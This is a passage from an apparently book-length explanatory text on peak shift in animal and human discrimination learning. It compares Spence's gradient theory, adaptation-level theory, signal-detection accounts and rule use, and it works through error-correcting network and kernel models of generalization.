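Terrace's explanation has more trouble accounting for fear. Dunsmoor and LaBar (2013) taught people to fear an ambiguous blue-green color and used either a blue or a green as the S−, which was never followed by the unpleasant event. They then measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, across a range of colors. The two groups' gradients leaned in opposite directions, each away from that group's S−. The S− was the safe color, so participants had no obvious reason to find it unpleasant. The gradients did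 not necessarily have a new peak, but they leaned in the direction that peak shift would predict. Aversion to the S− may strengthen the effect in pigeons without being necessary for it.

Dunsmoor and LaBar also asked their participants what color the trained stimulus was. Those who had learned with a blue S− were more likely to call it green, and those who had learned with a green S− were more likely to call it blue. *Stimulus Control and Performance* makes the simpler assumption that reward and punishment give value to simple objects without changing how they look. The color names don't refute this assumption, because participants may only have changed how they used the words. But they raise the possibility that discrimination training moves the trained stimulus on the learner's internal scale. If it does, the distance between S+ and S− before training would be the wrong one to use.

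### Longer training and longer testing

If the peak shift depends on how an animal learned, it might fade once the learning is long past. Terrace examined this in 1966 with four pigeons. All four showed a peak shift after 30 sessions of discrimination training (about 1,500 minutes), two did after 45 sessions, and only one did after 60.

Four birds are a small sample, and later results were less orderly. Dukhayyil and colleagues varied the length of the extra training in 1973 and found no clear pattern, according to Behaviorist Book Club's summary. After a great deal of training, some birds still had a shifted peak and others did not. How fast a bird pecked at the S+ just before the test did not predict whether it would show a shift. The safest reading is that long training can remove the shift in some animals, but the number of sessions does not predict when.

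A test can also change the curve it measures. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found a peak shift in people at the start of testing, but as the test went on, the curve began to rise steadily to the end of the range. They suggest that the test stimuli gave people the information they needed to work out a rule. Averaging all the test trials in such an experiment would mix the two curves, and the researcher could miss both.

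### From loud noises to exaggerated eggs

In Huff and colleagues' 1975 experiment, the rats trained with two loudnesses of noise also produced steadily rising curves, so such a curve doesn't require a rule. "Peak shift" fits these gradients poorly because no peak appeared in the range tested, but they share its main feature, since some untrained stimuli drew more responding than the S+ did.

The overlap model from *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, which subtracts a stimulus's overlap with the S− from its overlap with the S+, gives a short derivation of this result. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the lists of receptor activities for the S+ and the S−. The stimuli on the straight line through them are

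s(x) = x s⁺ + (1 − x) s⁻,

so that x = 0 gives the S−, x = 1 gives the S+, and anything above 1 lies beyond the S+. Putting s(x) into the difference of overlaps gives

D(x) = ‖s⁺ − s⁻‖² x + constant.

D increases with x because x is multiplied by a squared length, which is always positive. Suppose the S− is a noise that activates four receptors at 0.4 each, and the S+ is a louder noise that activates the same four at 0.6. D is then 0.32 for the S− and 0.48 for the S+. For an even louder noise that activates them at 0.8, D is 0.64. If the quieter noise is the S+ instead, D increases as the noise gets quieter, even below the level of the S+.

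D ranks the stimuli but does not give the number of responses. The line ends where the receptors reach their maximum or stop responding. The curve for hue has a peak because a change in wavelength does not follow a straight line in this space. As the wavelength changes, a receptor's activity rises and then falls, so lights beyond some point overlap less and less with the S+.

Ghirlanda and Enquist draw a prediction from this that does not follow from the usual contrast between hue and loudness. Two lamps side by side illustrate it. The S+ sets the left lamp to 3 and the right one to 7, and the S− does the reverse. A test stimulus with the lamps at 1 and 9 has the same total brightness as both, but it lies beyond the S+ on the line from the S− through the S+, so the model predicts a stronger response to it than to the S+. On this view, a rearrangement of stimulation can also produce a rising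 gradient, as long as each receptor keeps changing in the same direction.

Ghirlanda and Enquist point to a possible natural case in an experiment that Koehler and Zagarus published in 1937 with ringed plovers, small shorebirds whose eggs have dark brown speckles on a light brown background. Given a choice of eggs to sit on, the plovers preferred dummies with black spots on white to their own species' eggs. The dummies have darker spots and a lighter background than real eggs, so some of the bird's receptors are less active and others more. Ghirlanda and Enquist do not consider the experiment conclusive.

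The spotted dummy is a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural or trained one. So is the darkest butterfly dummy in the earlier experiment with male graylings. Ethologists traditionally explained such preferences by inherited mechanisms and psychologists explained peak shift by learning, so the two kinds of finding stayed in separate literatures. Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude in their review that the two do not differ in principle. They argue that both arise where the influence of stimuli that call for a response interferes with the influence of stimuli that don't, and that it makes little difference whether evolution or training supplied those stimuli.

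For the plover, the S+ would be the eggs of its species, and the S− would be everything around the nest that a plover gains nothing by sitting on, such as pebbles and bare sand. A boldly spotted white egg differs from sand even more than a real egg does. This explanation is plausible, but a biologist who already knows the preference could find an S− to fit almost any result. Hanson chose the S− before he tested his birds, and Huff and colleagues showed that exchanging the S+ and S− reversed the gradient, an exchange that nobody can make in a species' evolutionary past.

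Animals sometimes seem to respond more to an exaggerated stimulus than to the trained one even without an S−. Rats trained to approach a panel of one length responded more to a panel twice as long, although no shorter panel had gone unrewarded. Hanson's control birds, also trained without an S−, pecked most at the trained color. The overlap model can explain the difference if the chamber without a panel counts as an S− for the rats. Approaching a bare wall brings no reward, and a bare wall is the zero point on a scale of length, so the strongest response would shift toward longer panels. An unlit key would not cause a similar shift in pigeons because darkness has no position on a scale of hue.

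The claim describes behavior fairly well. In both peak shift and inherited preferences, the strongest response goes to a stimulus that differs from the S− more than the S+ does. This does not show that the same brain process is responsible for both. In peak shift, the experimenter knows the S− and can predict the direction of the error, whereas researchers studying an inherited preference usually have to infer the S− from the error itself.

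### Where peak shift fails

Livesey and McLaren write that peak shift is widely and consistently reported in animal learning and that most laboratory animals show it. Behaviorist Book Club summarizes an experiment in which horses pressed for grain and responded most to a stimulus further from the S− than the S+ was. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, however, bumblebees that had learned to visit one color and not another chose the next color beyond the S+ about as often as the S+ itself. The paper calls this a weak peak shift, though it would be as accurate to say that the top of the curve had broadened on one side.

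The effect of discrimination difficulty on the size of the shift is less settled than Hanson thought. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones (2007) trained poultry chicks to tell rewarded colors from unrewarded ones. The chicks showed peak shift, but the shift was smaller after a fine discrimination than after a coarse one. *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization* reports less peak shift in people when the S+ and S− were more alike, and describes this as a contrast with similar studies in animals. Since the chicks showed the same pattern, the contrast may not be only between people and animals. Given these results and the four equal peaks in Gray's reading of Hanson, the direction of the shift is much better supported than any rule about its size.

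Most early demonstrations of peak shift used pigeons and colored lights, but the effect also appeared with other stimuli. Pierrel and Sherman had already found it in rats with sounds when Norman Guttman suggested in 1965 that it might be limited to wavelength, after Jenkins and Harrison had failed to find it with tones. Two teams found it in pigeons with tilted lines in 1967 and 1968.

Gray's own work casts doubt on the lines. He and colleagues at the University of Windsor had tried and failed three times to produce a peak shift with them, although the pigeons learned the discriminations easily. One colleague, Clarkson, suspected that the training schedule was the reason. In the successful studies, the birds had first worked with the S+ alone. In one of those studies, they saw the S+ for a total of 1,260 minutes and the S− for 420, while Clarkson's birds had seen both for the same amount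 of time.

For his thesis, Gray therefore trained 20 pigeons with a vertical line alone before he introduced an S−. The S− was a line tilted to the right by 30 degrees for one group of five, 45 degrees for a second and 60 degrees for a third. The fourth group, a control, had a lit key without a line as its S−. In the extinction test with 12 orientations, none of the 15 birds with a tilted S− showed a peak shift. They did show behavioral contrast, so the training had affected them in one of the usual ways.

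The test lines were 15 degrees apart, so a shift of 5 degrees would have left the measured peak at the vertical. The smallest difference between S+ and S− was 30 degrees, which may also have made the discrimination too easy for the birds. Neither possibility explains why other researchers found a shift with lines. Gray notes that journals seldom report negative results. The published successes therefore don't show how many attempts with stimuli other than color failed.

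## Why does the peak move?

In Spence's theory, from which Hanson drew his predictions, a tendency to respond (excitation) spreads from the S+, and a tendency to hold back (inhibition) spreads from the S−. Under this theory, how strongly the animal responds to any stimulus depends on the excitation minus the inhibition at that stimulus.

### Subtracting one curve from the other

Suppose that both curves are Gaussians with a standard deviation σ of 15 nanometers. Excitation has a height of 1 at the S+ of 550 nanometers, and inhibition has a height of 0.6 at an S− of 560. The net tendency to respond at wavelength x is then

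N(x) = e^(−(x − 550)²/2σ²) − 0.6 e^(−(x − 560)²/2σ²).

At the S+, excitation is 1 and inhibition is 0.48, which leaves 0.52. At 544 nanometers, excitation is 0.92 and inhibition is 0.34, which leaves 0.58, the highest value at any wavelength. The peak has moved 6 nanometers from the S+, in the direction away from the S−, to a color that never appeared in training.

The peak moves because the excitation curve is nearly flat around its top. Going from 550 to 544 nanometers lowers excitation by only 0.08, while inhibition, whose curve is steep in that region, falls by 0.14, so the net response rises. Further out, excitation falls faster than inhibition, and the net response declines. With an S− at 590 nanometers, there is hardly any inhibition at the S+, and the peak moves by only about 0.6 nanometers.

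The peak shift depends on the curve's flat top. If both curves are Shepard's pointed exponentials with the same steepness, the peak stays at 550. Past that point, on the side away from the S−, excitation and inhibition fall by the same proportion with each nanometer, so the difference between them falls too. Explaining peak shift with both Shepard's law and Spence's subtraction therefore requires something, such as perceptual noise, to round off the point.

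*Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization* (Lee, Hayes and Lovibond, 2018) notes that Spence's account assumes a taller and narrower curve for excitation than for inhibition, and that Honig and colleagues confirmed this in 1963. The theory also covers stimuli between the S+ and the S−. Researchers who study animals' moods often train an S+ and an S− and then present a stimulus in between to see whether the animal responds optimistically. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, a review of such tests, warns that interacting gradients may account for part of the response. In the example above, the gradients alone give a net tendency of 0.38 at 555 nanometers, regardless of the animal's mood.

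### A peak that is too high

In Spence's theory, training with an S− can only subtract from responding. A bird trained with the S+ alone has a peak of 1 in this example, so any bird also trained with an S− must have a lower peak. Hanson's group with an S− of 570 nanometers peaked higher than the control group, but the example predicts a peak only 0.80 times as high as the control group's.

Changing the numbers in the example doesn't correct the theory's prediction of the peak's height, because any change that better suppresses responding at the S− makes that prediction worse. The example leaves a net tendency of 0.20 at the S−, although well-trained pigeons hardly peck there. Raising the inhibition to 0.8 reduces that tendency to about zero and moves the peak further, to 542 nanometers, but it also lowers the peak from 0.58 to 0.48.

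A defender of Spence can attribute the extra height to behavioral contrast. If contrast multiplied the whole curve by 1.5, the predicted height of 0.80 would become 1.2 and the peak would stay where it was. This is a reasonable repair, since contrast and peak shift can each occur without the other, but Spence's own theory would still not explain the peak's height. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* treats the two effects together, using a positive and a negative Gaussian on the brain's map of colors. However, it describes the bird as learning by errorless training, which abolished the shift in Terrace's pigeons.

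Subtracting one Gaussian from another also fails to fit data on loudness. The resulting curve always falls again beyond the shifted peak, but responding in Huff and colleagues' rats rose to the end of the range. Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model also uses subtraction but doesn't have this problem.

More complex discriminations have required other changes. *The nature of discrimination learning in pigeons* tested whether interacting gradients could explain how the birds solve a patterning problem, in which food depends on the combination of stimuli. The results supported John Pearce's later version of the theory, but only after a change to his rule for the gradient's shape. Researchers have revised the shapes of the curves more than the idea of opposed gradients itself.

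### Judging stimuli against a running average

Adaptation-level theory explains peak shift without inhibition. It holds that an animal or person keeps a running average of the stimuli it has met, the adaptation level, and judges each new stimulus by its relation to that average. With an S+ of 550 nanometers and an S− of 560, the average in training is 555, so the learner comes to respond to lights about 5 nanometers below average. If the many lights shown in the test average 550, the adaptation level drifts down to 550. The learner still responds to lights about 5 nanometers below average, so the peak moves to about 545.

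The two theories make different predictions for Hanson's groups. In the table, the predictions for Spence's theory use the Gaussians from the worked example. The predictions for adaptation level assume that the test lights averaged 550 nanometers and that this average fully replaced the training average. The last column gives the average peaks that Gray reports.

| S− (nm) | Spence: peak (nm) | Spence: height | Adaptation level: peak (nm) | Hanson's pigeons: peak (nm) |
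|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 1.00 | 550 | 550 |
| 555 | 545 | 0.47 | 547.5 | 540 |
| 560 | 544 | 0.58 | 545 | 540 |
| 570 | 546 | 0.80 | 540 | 540 |
| 590 | 549 | 0.98 | 530 | 540 |

Neither theory matches Hanson's results as it stands, but Spence's is easier to fix. If both curves have a standard deviation of 25 nanometers instead of 15, the predicted response is higher at 540 than at 530 or 550 in all four groups, so Hanson's widely spaced test lights would have shown a peak at 540. The drawback is that the control gradient would still be at half its height 29 nanometers from the S+. Adaptation-level theory is harder to fix because of the group with an S− of 555. That group's average can move by only 2.5 nanometers, however much weight the test lights get, which is too little to put the peak at 540.

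Other experiments favor adaptation level, which predicts a smaller shift after a finer discrimination. Baddeley and colleagues found this pattern in chicks, and people have shown it too. Spence's theory usually predicts the reverse. If inhibition is always just strong enough to stop responding to the S−, the theory predicts that the shift grows from 3 to 8 to 11 nanometers as the S− moves closer to the S+, from 570 to 560 to 555 nanometers.

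The theories' predictions differ more sharply when most of the test stimuli lie beyond the S−, because the average can then fall beyond it too. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* describes an experiment by Thomas and colleagues (1991) with 11 lights of increasing intensity. For one group of people, the second light was the S+ and the fourth was the S−. Spence's theory predicts a peak below the second light. Adaptation level predicts one at about 4.2, because most of the test lights were brighter than either training light. The peak moved toward the S−, which Spence's subtraction cannot produce. In 2007 Bizo and McMahon got a similar result with a red square that stayed on for different lengths of time. The peak fell between the S+ and the S−, though it moved much less than adaptation level predicted.

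*A step to the left and a jump to the right* repeated the test with 24 students and 11 shorter durations. With the tenth duration as the S+ and the eighth as the S−, Spence's theory predicts a peak above 10, and adaptation-level theory predicts one at 7.98. The observed peak was at 9.09, below the S+ as adaptation-level theory predicts, but the shift was again smaller than predicted.

This value is weaker evidence than it looks because it is the gradient's mean, not its peak. Only one test duration was longer than the S+, while nine were shorter. If people picked the tenth duration (the S+) six times, the ninth and eleventh four times each, and the eighth twice, the peak would be at the S+ but the mean would be 9.75. Part of the apparent shift toward the S− may therefore come from the test range ending just above the S+.

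Adaptation level also does not easily explain why Terrace's errorless pigeons showed no peak shift. They saw both colors during training, as the other birds did, so their averages, and therefore their peaks, should have moved in the test. Spence's theory can explain this result if inhibition builds up only when an animal responds and gets nothing, since these birds hardly ever did. It is less clear how either theory explains why several days of the S+ followed by several days of the S− produce no shift, because both the inhibition and the average should still be there.

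Adaptation-level theory and Spence's theory both assume that the learner treats the stimuli as points on a continuous scale. In a second experiment, *A step to the left and a jump to the right* showed 24 new participants tilted lines, with the eighth line as the S+ and the tenth as the S−, and suggested that they think of the S+ as the hand of a clock. Their responses averaged 7.87, compared with 6.62 for people who saw the same lines without the suggestion. Naming a time apparently fixed the S+ in memory, so neither the S− nor the test range could displace it.

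Pigeons can do something similar without words. Spetch and Cheng (1998) trained them to peck after one duration and not after another, and found a gradient with a step instead of a peak. The birds pecked at a high rate after any duration closer to the S+ than to the S−, and at a low rate after the rest.

### Choosing under uncertainty

Spence's theory and adaptation level describe mechanisms, while a third account concerns what an animal should do when it is unsure what it is looking at. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) bases this account on signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding from noisy evidence, and describes peak shift as a response bias that arises from uncertainty.

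Suppose a bee encounters rewarded flowers at 550 nanometers and unrewarded ones at 560, equally often, and the wavelength it perceives varies around the true one with a standard deviation of 5 nanometers. A flower that looks like 550 has a 0.88 probability of being rewarded. One that looks like 545 has a 0.98 probability, because an unrewarded flower would hardly ever look like that. The bee therefore does better to prefer the flower that looks like 545, even though the one that looks like 550 matches the average rewarded flower.

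On these assumptions, the probability keeps rising as the color gets further from the S−, so the curve has no peak. A peak appears if one in six of the flowers the bee might meet is of another kind, unrewarded and equally likely to be any color in a band 100 nanometers wide. The probability of reward is then highest at 546 nanometers, where it is 0.91, and falls to 0.73 at 540 and 0.18 at 535. The shape of the gradient therefore depends on what else the animal thinks it might meet, which it can't learn from either training stimulus.

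The account predicts a smaller shift when the animal is more certain. *Flowers help bees cope with uncertainty signal* tested this by examining whether scent makes bumblebees surer of a flower's color. Bees trained with scented flowers learned the colors more easily and showed less peak shift. This fits the prediction, but bees that learn more easily also make fewer unrewarded visits, and Terrace's explanation would predict a smaller shift for that reason alone.

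The peak should also move further if visiting the S− does harm, because a cautious animal should keep further away from it. Grusec's shocks produced or enlarged the shift in pigeons. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports the opposite change in bumblebees that got a high-quality reward after training. They chose an ambiguous color on the S− side more often than control bees did, and their peak shift seemed weaker. An animal that expects more from a visit can take more risks, so the signal-detection account explains both findings without extra assumptions. It can also explain why long training sometimes removes the shift, if practice makes the animal more certain.

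Peak shift is harder to explain by the animal's uncertainty when the S+ and the S− are very different. Hanson's pigeons could easily tell 550 nanometers from 590, and the peak still moved. The uncertainty would have to come from something other than vision, perhaps the bird's memory of which colors brought food. That is possible, but an experimenter who cannot measure the uncertainty separately can always assume there was enough of it to move the peak.

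### People who find a rule

Another possibility with human gradients is that averaging across people produces a shifted peak that appears in no individual's behavior. For example, half of a group might think "the bluer, the more likely" and rate the S+, the next bluer color and the bluest color at 70, 85 and 90. The other half might judge by similarity to the S+ and rate the same colors at 90, 85 and 20. The averages are 80, 85 and 55, so the peak is one step from the S+, at a color that neither half rated highest.

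Lee, Hayes and Lovibond looked for this in two experiments with 11 colors between green and blue. The sixth color was the S+ and the fourth was the S−. In the first experiment, participants predicted whether a vending machine would deliver a snack when it displayed a colored circle, then described any rule they had noticed. Of the 46 people who were trained with an S− and learned the task, 34 reported a "bluer" or "greener" rule and 11 reported going by similarity to the S+. The average rating was highest at the seventh color, but neither the rise to it nor the fall beyond it was statistically reliable.

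The second experiment used electric shocks instead of snacks, and the groups were closer in size, with 14 people reporting a directional rule and 18 reporting similarity. This time the average had a clear peak at the seventh color. The directional-rule group's ratings rose and then leveled off, while the similarity group's rose and fell. The similarity group also gave its highest average rating to the seventh color, but the data were more than three times as likely if its true ratings for the sixth and seventh colors were equal. Only one of the 18 individually showed a clear peak shift.

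Lee, Hayes and Lovibond conclude that a shifted average does not by itself support theories like Spence's. They acknowledge that adaptation level could also have caused the shift, since the average color was the fifth in training and the sixth in the test, which predicts a peak at exactly the seventh color. They consider this explanation less likely because earlier demonstrations of the adaptation-level effect mostly used much more lopsided tests. Averaging can't explain Hanson's result, though, since 21 of his 24 pigeons showed the shift individually.

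A single person can also change from one kind of gradient to the other. In Livesey and McLaren's *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (2009), people showed a peak shift early on and a rising curve later. They had learned to press one key for a shade of green and another for a very similar shade, with unrelated patterns shown between the colors to make comparison difficult. In this kind of task, each shade serves as the S− for the other's key, so the peak can shift outward on both sides.

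In their second experiment, Livesey and McLaren asked participants afterward whether they had noticed how the trained colors differed. The 42 who described the difference correctly had shown no peak shift at any stage. The 32 who couldn't accounted for nearly all of the change during the test, and they came to apply the correct rule without feedback on their answers. Livesey and McLaren suggest that people may have noticed that they tended to press left for bluer squares and turned the habit into a rule.

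Adaptation-level theory explains these results poorly. The test colors in the first experiment were spread evenly around the trained ones, so the average should not have moved, but a shift was present from the start. Spence's theory explains the early curve but not the later one. Very broad gradients could produce a rising curve even if the person used no rule, but that person's gradients would have to broaden greatly within a few minutes.

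The questionnaire only links noticing the difference to a rising curve. Experiments that make the rule harder to find give better evidence of a cause. Livesey and McLaren (2018), in *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension*, describe one by Jones and McLaren (1999), in which people learned to classify two brightnesses of green. Normally, their accuracy rose all the way to the extremes of brightness. When the experimenters halved the training or made the correct answer less predictable, most people failed to find the rule, and accuracy peaked close to the trained stimuli. Complex material has a similar effect. Livesey and McLaren also describe a 1998 study in which Wills and Mackintosh trained pigeons and people to classify patterns made of many abstract shapes, and both species gave similar peak-shifted gradients.

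Lee and Livesey let people find a rule and then made it less useful for one group. People learned to sort patterns of nine circles into two categories that differed in both the color and the size of the circles. In the test, one group could apply its rule on every trial, while the other could apply it on only half, because the color varied on some trials and the size on the rest. Accuracy rose to the extremes in the first group, but the second group showed a peak shift. A later analysis of the second group found that accuracy rose to the extremes after trials on which the rule had worked and was peak-shifted after trials on which it had not.

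If that analysis is right, the same people had learned both the rule and how the trained patterns looked, and could switch between the two from trial to trial. Lee and Livesey are tempted to attribute the peak-shifted responses to the learning process that error-correction models describe in animals, but they acknowledge that people may have resorted to a second rule, based on similarity to the category they had seen.

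## Do artificial networks produce the same curves?

The error-correction models that Lee and Livesey mean are simple enough to work by hand. An error-correction rule changes a network's weights in proportion to the gap between the network's output and a target. The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published such a rule for electronic circuits in 1960, and Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published one for animal conditioning in 1972. In *Spherical Units as Dynamic Consequential Regions*, Stephen Hanson (not the Hanson who trained pigeons) and Gluck describe the Rescorla-Wagner rule as a special case of the Widrow-Hoff rule. Donald Blough built a model of generalization on the same idea in 1975.

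### Weights that stimuli share

The simplest network has a row of inputs and one output, y. Each input i has an activity xᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the output is the sum of the activities multiplied by their weights. The target t is 1 if food follows and 0 if it doesn't. After each trial, every weight changes by

Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ,

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. An inactive input keeps its weight, and nothing changes once the output is right.

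Suppose the S+ activates receptors 1 and 2, the S− activates receptors 2 and 3, and η is 0.25. The first trial with the S+ raises the first two weights from 0 to 0.25. The S− then produces an output of 0.25, which is too high because no food comes, so the rule lowers weight 2 to 0.19 and weight 3 to −0.06. After many more trials the weights settle at 2/3, 1/3 and −1/3, which produce an output of 1 for the S+ and 0 for the S−.

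With the S+ alone, weights 1 and 2 would both have settled at 1/2. Training with the S− lowers the weight of the shared receptor, so the weight of receptor 1 rises to compensate. A new stimulus that activates only receptor 1, at twice the usual strength, therefore produces an output of 4/3, more than the S+ does. After training with the S+ alone, it would have produced 1.

Cue competition follows from the same rule, because cues that occur together share one error. If a lit key has an activity of 2, a tone has an activity of 1, and every trial is rewarded, the key ends up contributing 0.8 of the output and the tone 0.2, so changing the tone hardly changes the output. In darkness the tone contributes all of the output, which is consistent with the steeper gradients of Rudolph and Van Houten's pigeons. If silent trials with the lit key go unrewarded, the key's weight falls to zero and the tone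 again contributes all of the output, which fits the steep gradients Jenkins and Harrison got after training with tone and silence.

In Blough's model, each stimulus activates a set of abstract elements, and similar stimuli activate similar sets. Ghirlanda and Enquist say the model produces realistic gradients, including peak shift. They object that nobody knows what the elements correspond to in the animal, and that the generalization factors Blough assumed cannot account for the effects of intensity. Their own model uses receptor activities, which physiologists can measure.

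### The kernel

One training step on an input a, with error e and learning rate η, changes the weights by ηe times a. It therefore changes the output for another input b by ηe(a·b), where a·b is the overlap between the two inputs. A function that gives how much training on one input changes the output for another is called a kernel, so the overlap that Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed as a measure of relatedness is the kernel of the simplest error-correcting network.

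Networks with several layers have kernels too. To calculate the kernel for two inputs, we find how sensitive the output for each input is to every weight, multiply the two sensitivities for each weight, and add up the products. In most networks the kernel changes during training, as the internal space did in Shepard and Kannappan's simulation. In very wide networks, which have many units in each layer, it hardly changes, so theorists can treat the trained network as a fixed kernel. AIhub's *a first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) explains that results for infinitely wide networks usually become accurate at widths of only a few hundred units.

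With a fixed kernel k and an output that starts at zero everywhere, training on an S+ and an S− can only produce a curve of the form

f(x) = c₊ k(x, S+) + c₋ k(x, S−),

because every step adds some multiple of one of the two kernels. If the kernel is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 15 nanometers, the width used above for Spence's theory, its value between 550 and 560 is 0.80. Training continues until the output is 1 at 550 and 0 at 560, so

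c₊ + 0.80c₋ = 1 and 0.80c₊ + c₋ = 0.

The solution is c₊ = 2.79 and c₋ = −2.23. The curve peaks at 542 nanometers with an output of 1.33, a third higher than at the rewarded color. The table lists the results for all of Hanson's groups.

| S− (nm) | c₊ | c₋ | Network: peak (nm) | Network: output at peak | Hanson's pigeons: peak (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – | 550 | 1.00 | 550 |
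| 555 | 9.51 | −9.00 | 539 | 2.17 | 540 |
| 560 | 2.79 | −2.23 | 542 | 1.33 | 540 |
| 570 | 1.20 | −0.49 | 547 | 1.03 | 540 |
| 590 | 1.00 | −0.03 | 550 | 1.00 | 540 |

This removes one difficulty with Spence's subtraction, in which an S− can only lower the peak. Here each unrewarded trial at 560 lowers the output at 550 below its target, the next rewarded trial at 550 raises it again, and the two opposing coefficients grow until both targets are met. The extra output appears at colors that training never corrected. The rule still doesn't produce behavioral contrast at the S+, because it holds the output there at 1.

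The predicted size of the shift fits Hanson's data poorly. With test lights 10 nanometers apart, this network's peak would appear at 540 for the groups with an S− of 555 or 560 and at 550 for the other two. Widening the kernel doesn't help. The peak for the 590 group appears at 540 only once the standard deviation reaches about 29 nanometers, and by then the peak for the 560 group appears at 530.

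An older experiment suggests a narrower kernel instead. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe pigeons that Harry Kalish and Norman Guttman trained with two rewarded wavelengths in 1957. When the wavelengths were 10 nanometers apart, responding had a single peak between them, only slightly higher than the response to either. When they were 30 nanometers apart, there were two peaks. Error correction accounts for the small difference in height. With the outputs for both trained wavelengths forced to 1, the example's kernel gives 1.05 at the midpoint of the closer pair, whereas adding two full-sized gradients would give 1.89. But a Gaussian kernel gives two peaks for the wider pair only if its standard deviation is below 15 nanometers. No single kernel of this kind fits both experiments, perhaps because pigeons don't perceive equal steps in wavelength as equal.

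The shift disappears when the kernel is Shepard's pointed exponential, as it did in Spence's subtraction. On the side of the S+ away from the S−, the two terms add up to exactly the curve that training with the S+ alone would have produced. Whether an error-correcting network shows peak shift therefore depends on the shape of its kernel near the trained input, which is hard to infer from the network's performance in training.

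The kernel in turn depends on how the network encodes its inputs. Hanson and Gluck discuss a 1988 model by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, which has one input for each feature of a stimulus and one for each pair of features. A stimulus with four features activates ten inputs. A second stimulus shares six of these inputs if it differs in one feature, three if it differs in two, and one if it differs in three. The number of shared inputs falls steeply at first and then more slowly, roughly in line with Shepard's law, though the learning rule has no term for distance.

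However, a network can produce a realistic gradient without learning the way people do. Hanson and Gluck built networks whose internal units each responded to a region of the stimulus space, with either a Gaussian profile or a Cauchy profile, which has much heavier tails. Averaged over many positions and widths, both profiles gave a gradient close to exponential. Despite this similarity, only the Cauchy network matched people in the order of difficulty of six classification tasks. In a second comparison, a standard network, whose units divide the space with flat boundaries, learned faster on the task that people found harder.

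### Straight lines through receptor space

The overlap model, d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻, is the same kind of sum with the coefficients fixed at 1 and −1. It only ranks stimuli, but training the simplest network by error correction also gives the size of the response to each one. For a stimulus s(x) on the straight line through the S− (at x = 0) and the S+ (at x = 1), the network's output is x. A stimulus as far beyond the S+ as the S+ is from the S− therefore gets an output of 2, and the output keeps growing in proportion to x for as long as the line continues.

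In the earlier example with noises at 0.4 (the S−) and 0.6 (the S+), the network's output for a noise at 0.8 is 2. This requires an additional constant input that represents the rest of the chamber. Without it, the output would be proportional to loudness and could not be 0 for the S− and 1 for the S+. Ghirlanda and Enquist's version represents this context with receptors of constant activity at the sides of the array.

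Hue follows a curved path through the same space, so after the same kind of training a linear network can produce either a peaked gradient or one that keeps rising, depending only on the direction in which the test stimuli move away from the S+.

For hue, the overlap model predicts as much negative peak shift as positive. Low pecking rates usually hide the negative shift. In a 1965 experiment cited by Ghirlanda and Enquist, Guttman avoided this problem by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 colors between 510 and 600 nanometers, so that they pecked at a fair rate across the whole range. He then trained them to tell 550 from 560. Their average gradient had a clear low point beyond the S−.

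Tilted lines are harder for the model to explain. Lines at all angles cross at the center, so any two of them overlap only in the same small region, and judging by the receptors alone, a tilt of 15 degrees is hardly closer to vertical than one of 45. Yet pigeons' gradients for tilt look like those for hue. Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge that their model cannot explain this in its present form. Presumably some later stage of processing represents the angle. In an artificial network, the layers between input and output would do this.

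### Errors, extinction and the course of training

Networks with one or more such intermediate layers, called multilayer perceptrons, do reproduce the basic animal findings. In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained multilayer perceptrons on the tasks given to animals in several published experiments. The networks generalized, showed peak shift and responded to changes in intensity as the animals had.

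Findings that depend on the course of training, such as the missing peak shift in Terrace's errorless pigeons, are a more demanding test. In *How training and testing histories affect generalisation*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2010) use the term path dependence for cases where two histories produce the same behavior in training but leave the animal in different internal states. The fixed-kernel example above has no path dependence, because if training with both lights continues until both errors vanish, only one pair of coefficients can give outputs of 1 and 0, whatever the order of the trials. A model with path dependence must stop training earlier, be exposed to other stimuli during training, or depart from this linear arithmetic in some other way.

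Ghirlanda and Enquist (2007), in *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, report that a simple network in the tradition of Blough's reproduces the effect of errorless learning on peak shift. They had developed the network to explain other findings, so this result is more convincing than a fit by a model built for the purpose. It also weakens the case for Terrace's explanation, which depends on his birds disliking the S−, because the network reproduces the effect without anything like dislike.

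The network in the worked example also reproduces the effect of extinction testing on peak shift, if it keeps learning during the test. Because the test is run without food, each test light has a target of 0, and the learning rule corrects large outputs more than small ones. With evenly spaced lights over a wide range, the first round of testing lowers the output most at about 538 nanometers. This is farther from the S+ than the peak at 542, so the peak moves back toward the S+. It moves only about half a nanometer by the time the output has dropped by a fifth.

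Ghirlanda and Enquist's third success was the central tendency effect, in which the peak moves toward the middle of the range of test stimuli. Adaptation-level theory attributes this shift to a running average in memory. They suggest that at least some effects of the stimulus range may come from basic associative memory instead, so evidence for adaptation level is not necessarily evidence against an error-correcting learner.

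Standard networks reproduce the shift's development over time less well. Partway through training in the worked example, when the output has reached 0.65 at the S+ and 0.32 at the S−, the peak is at 545 nanometers. It then moves steadily outward to 542 and stays there. The shift can be less predictable in animals and people. For example, three of Terrace's four pigeons lost their peak shift during prolonged training. Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting shifts in generalization gradients with perceptrons*, simulated learners being trained to distinguish sounds and found that commonly used perceptrons, with or without intermediate layers, fail to predict shifts that appear and then fade.

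Wisniewski and colleagues produced temporary shifts by changing the networks' output functions to resemble the tuning curves of cortical cells, each of which responds most to a preferred stimulus and less to those on either side. They made this change knowing what result it had to produce, so its new predictions test it better than its fit to that result. The altered networks predict that the shift will be largest after different numbers of trials in different individuals and will develop more slowly when the two sounds are easier to tell apart. They also predict that whether the shift lasts depends on which dimension of the sounds the learner uses and how the brain encodes that dimension.

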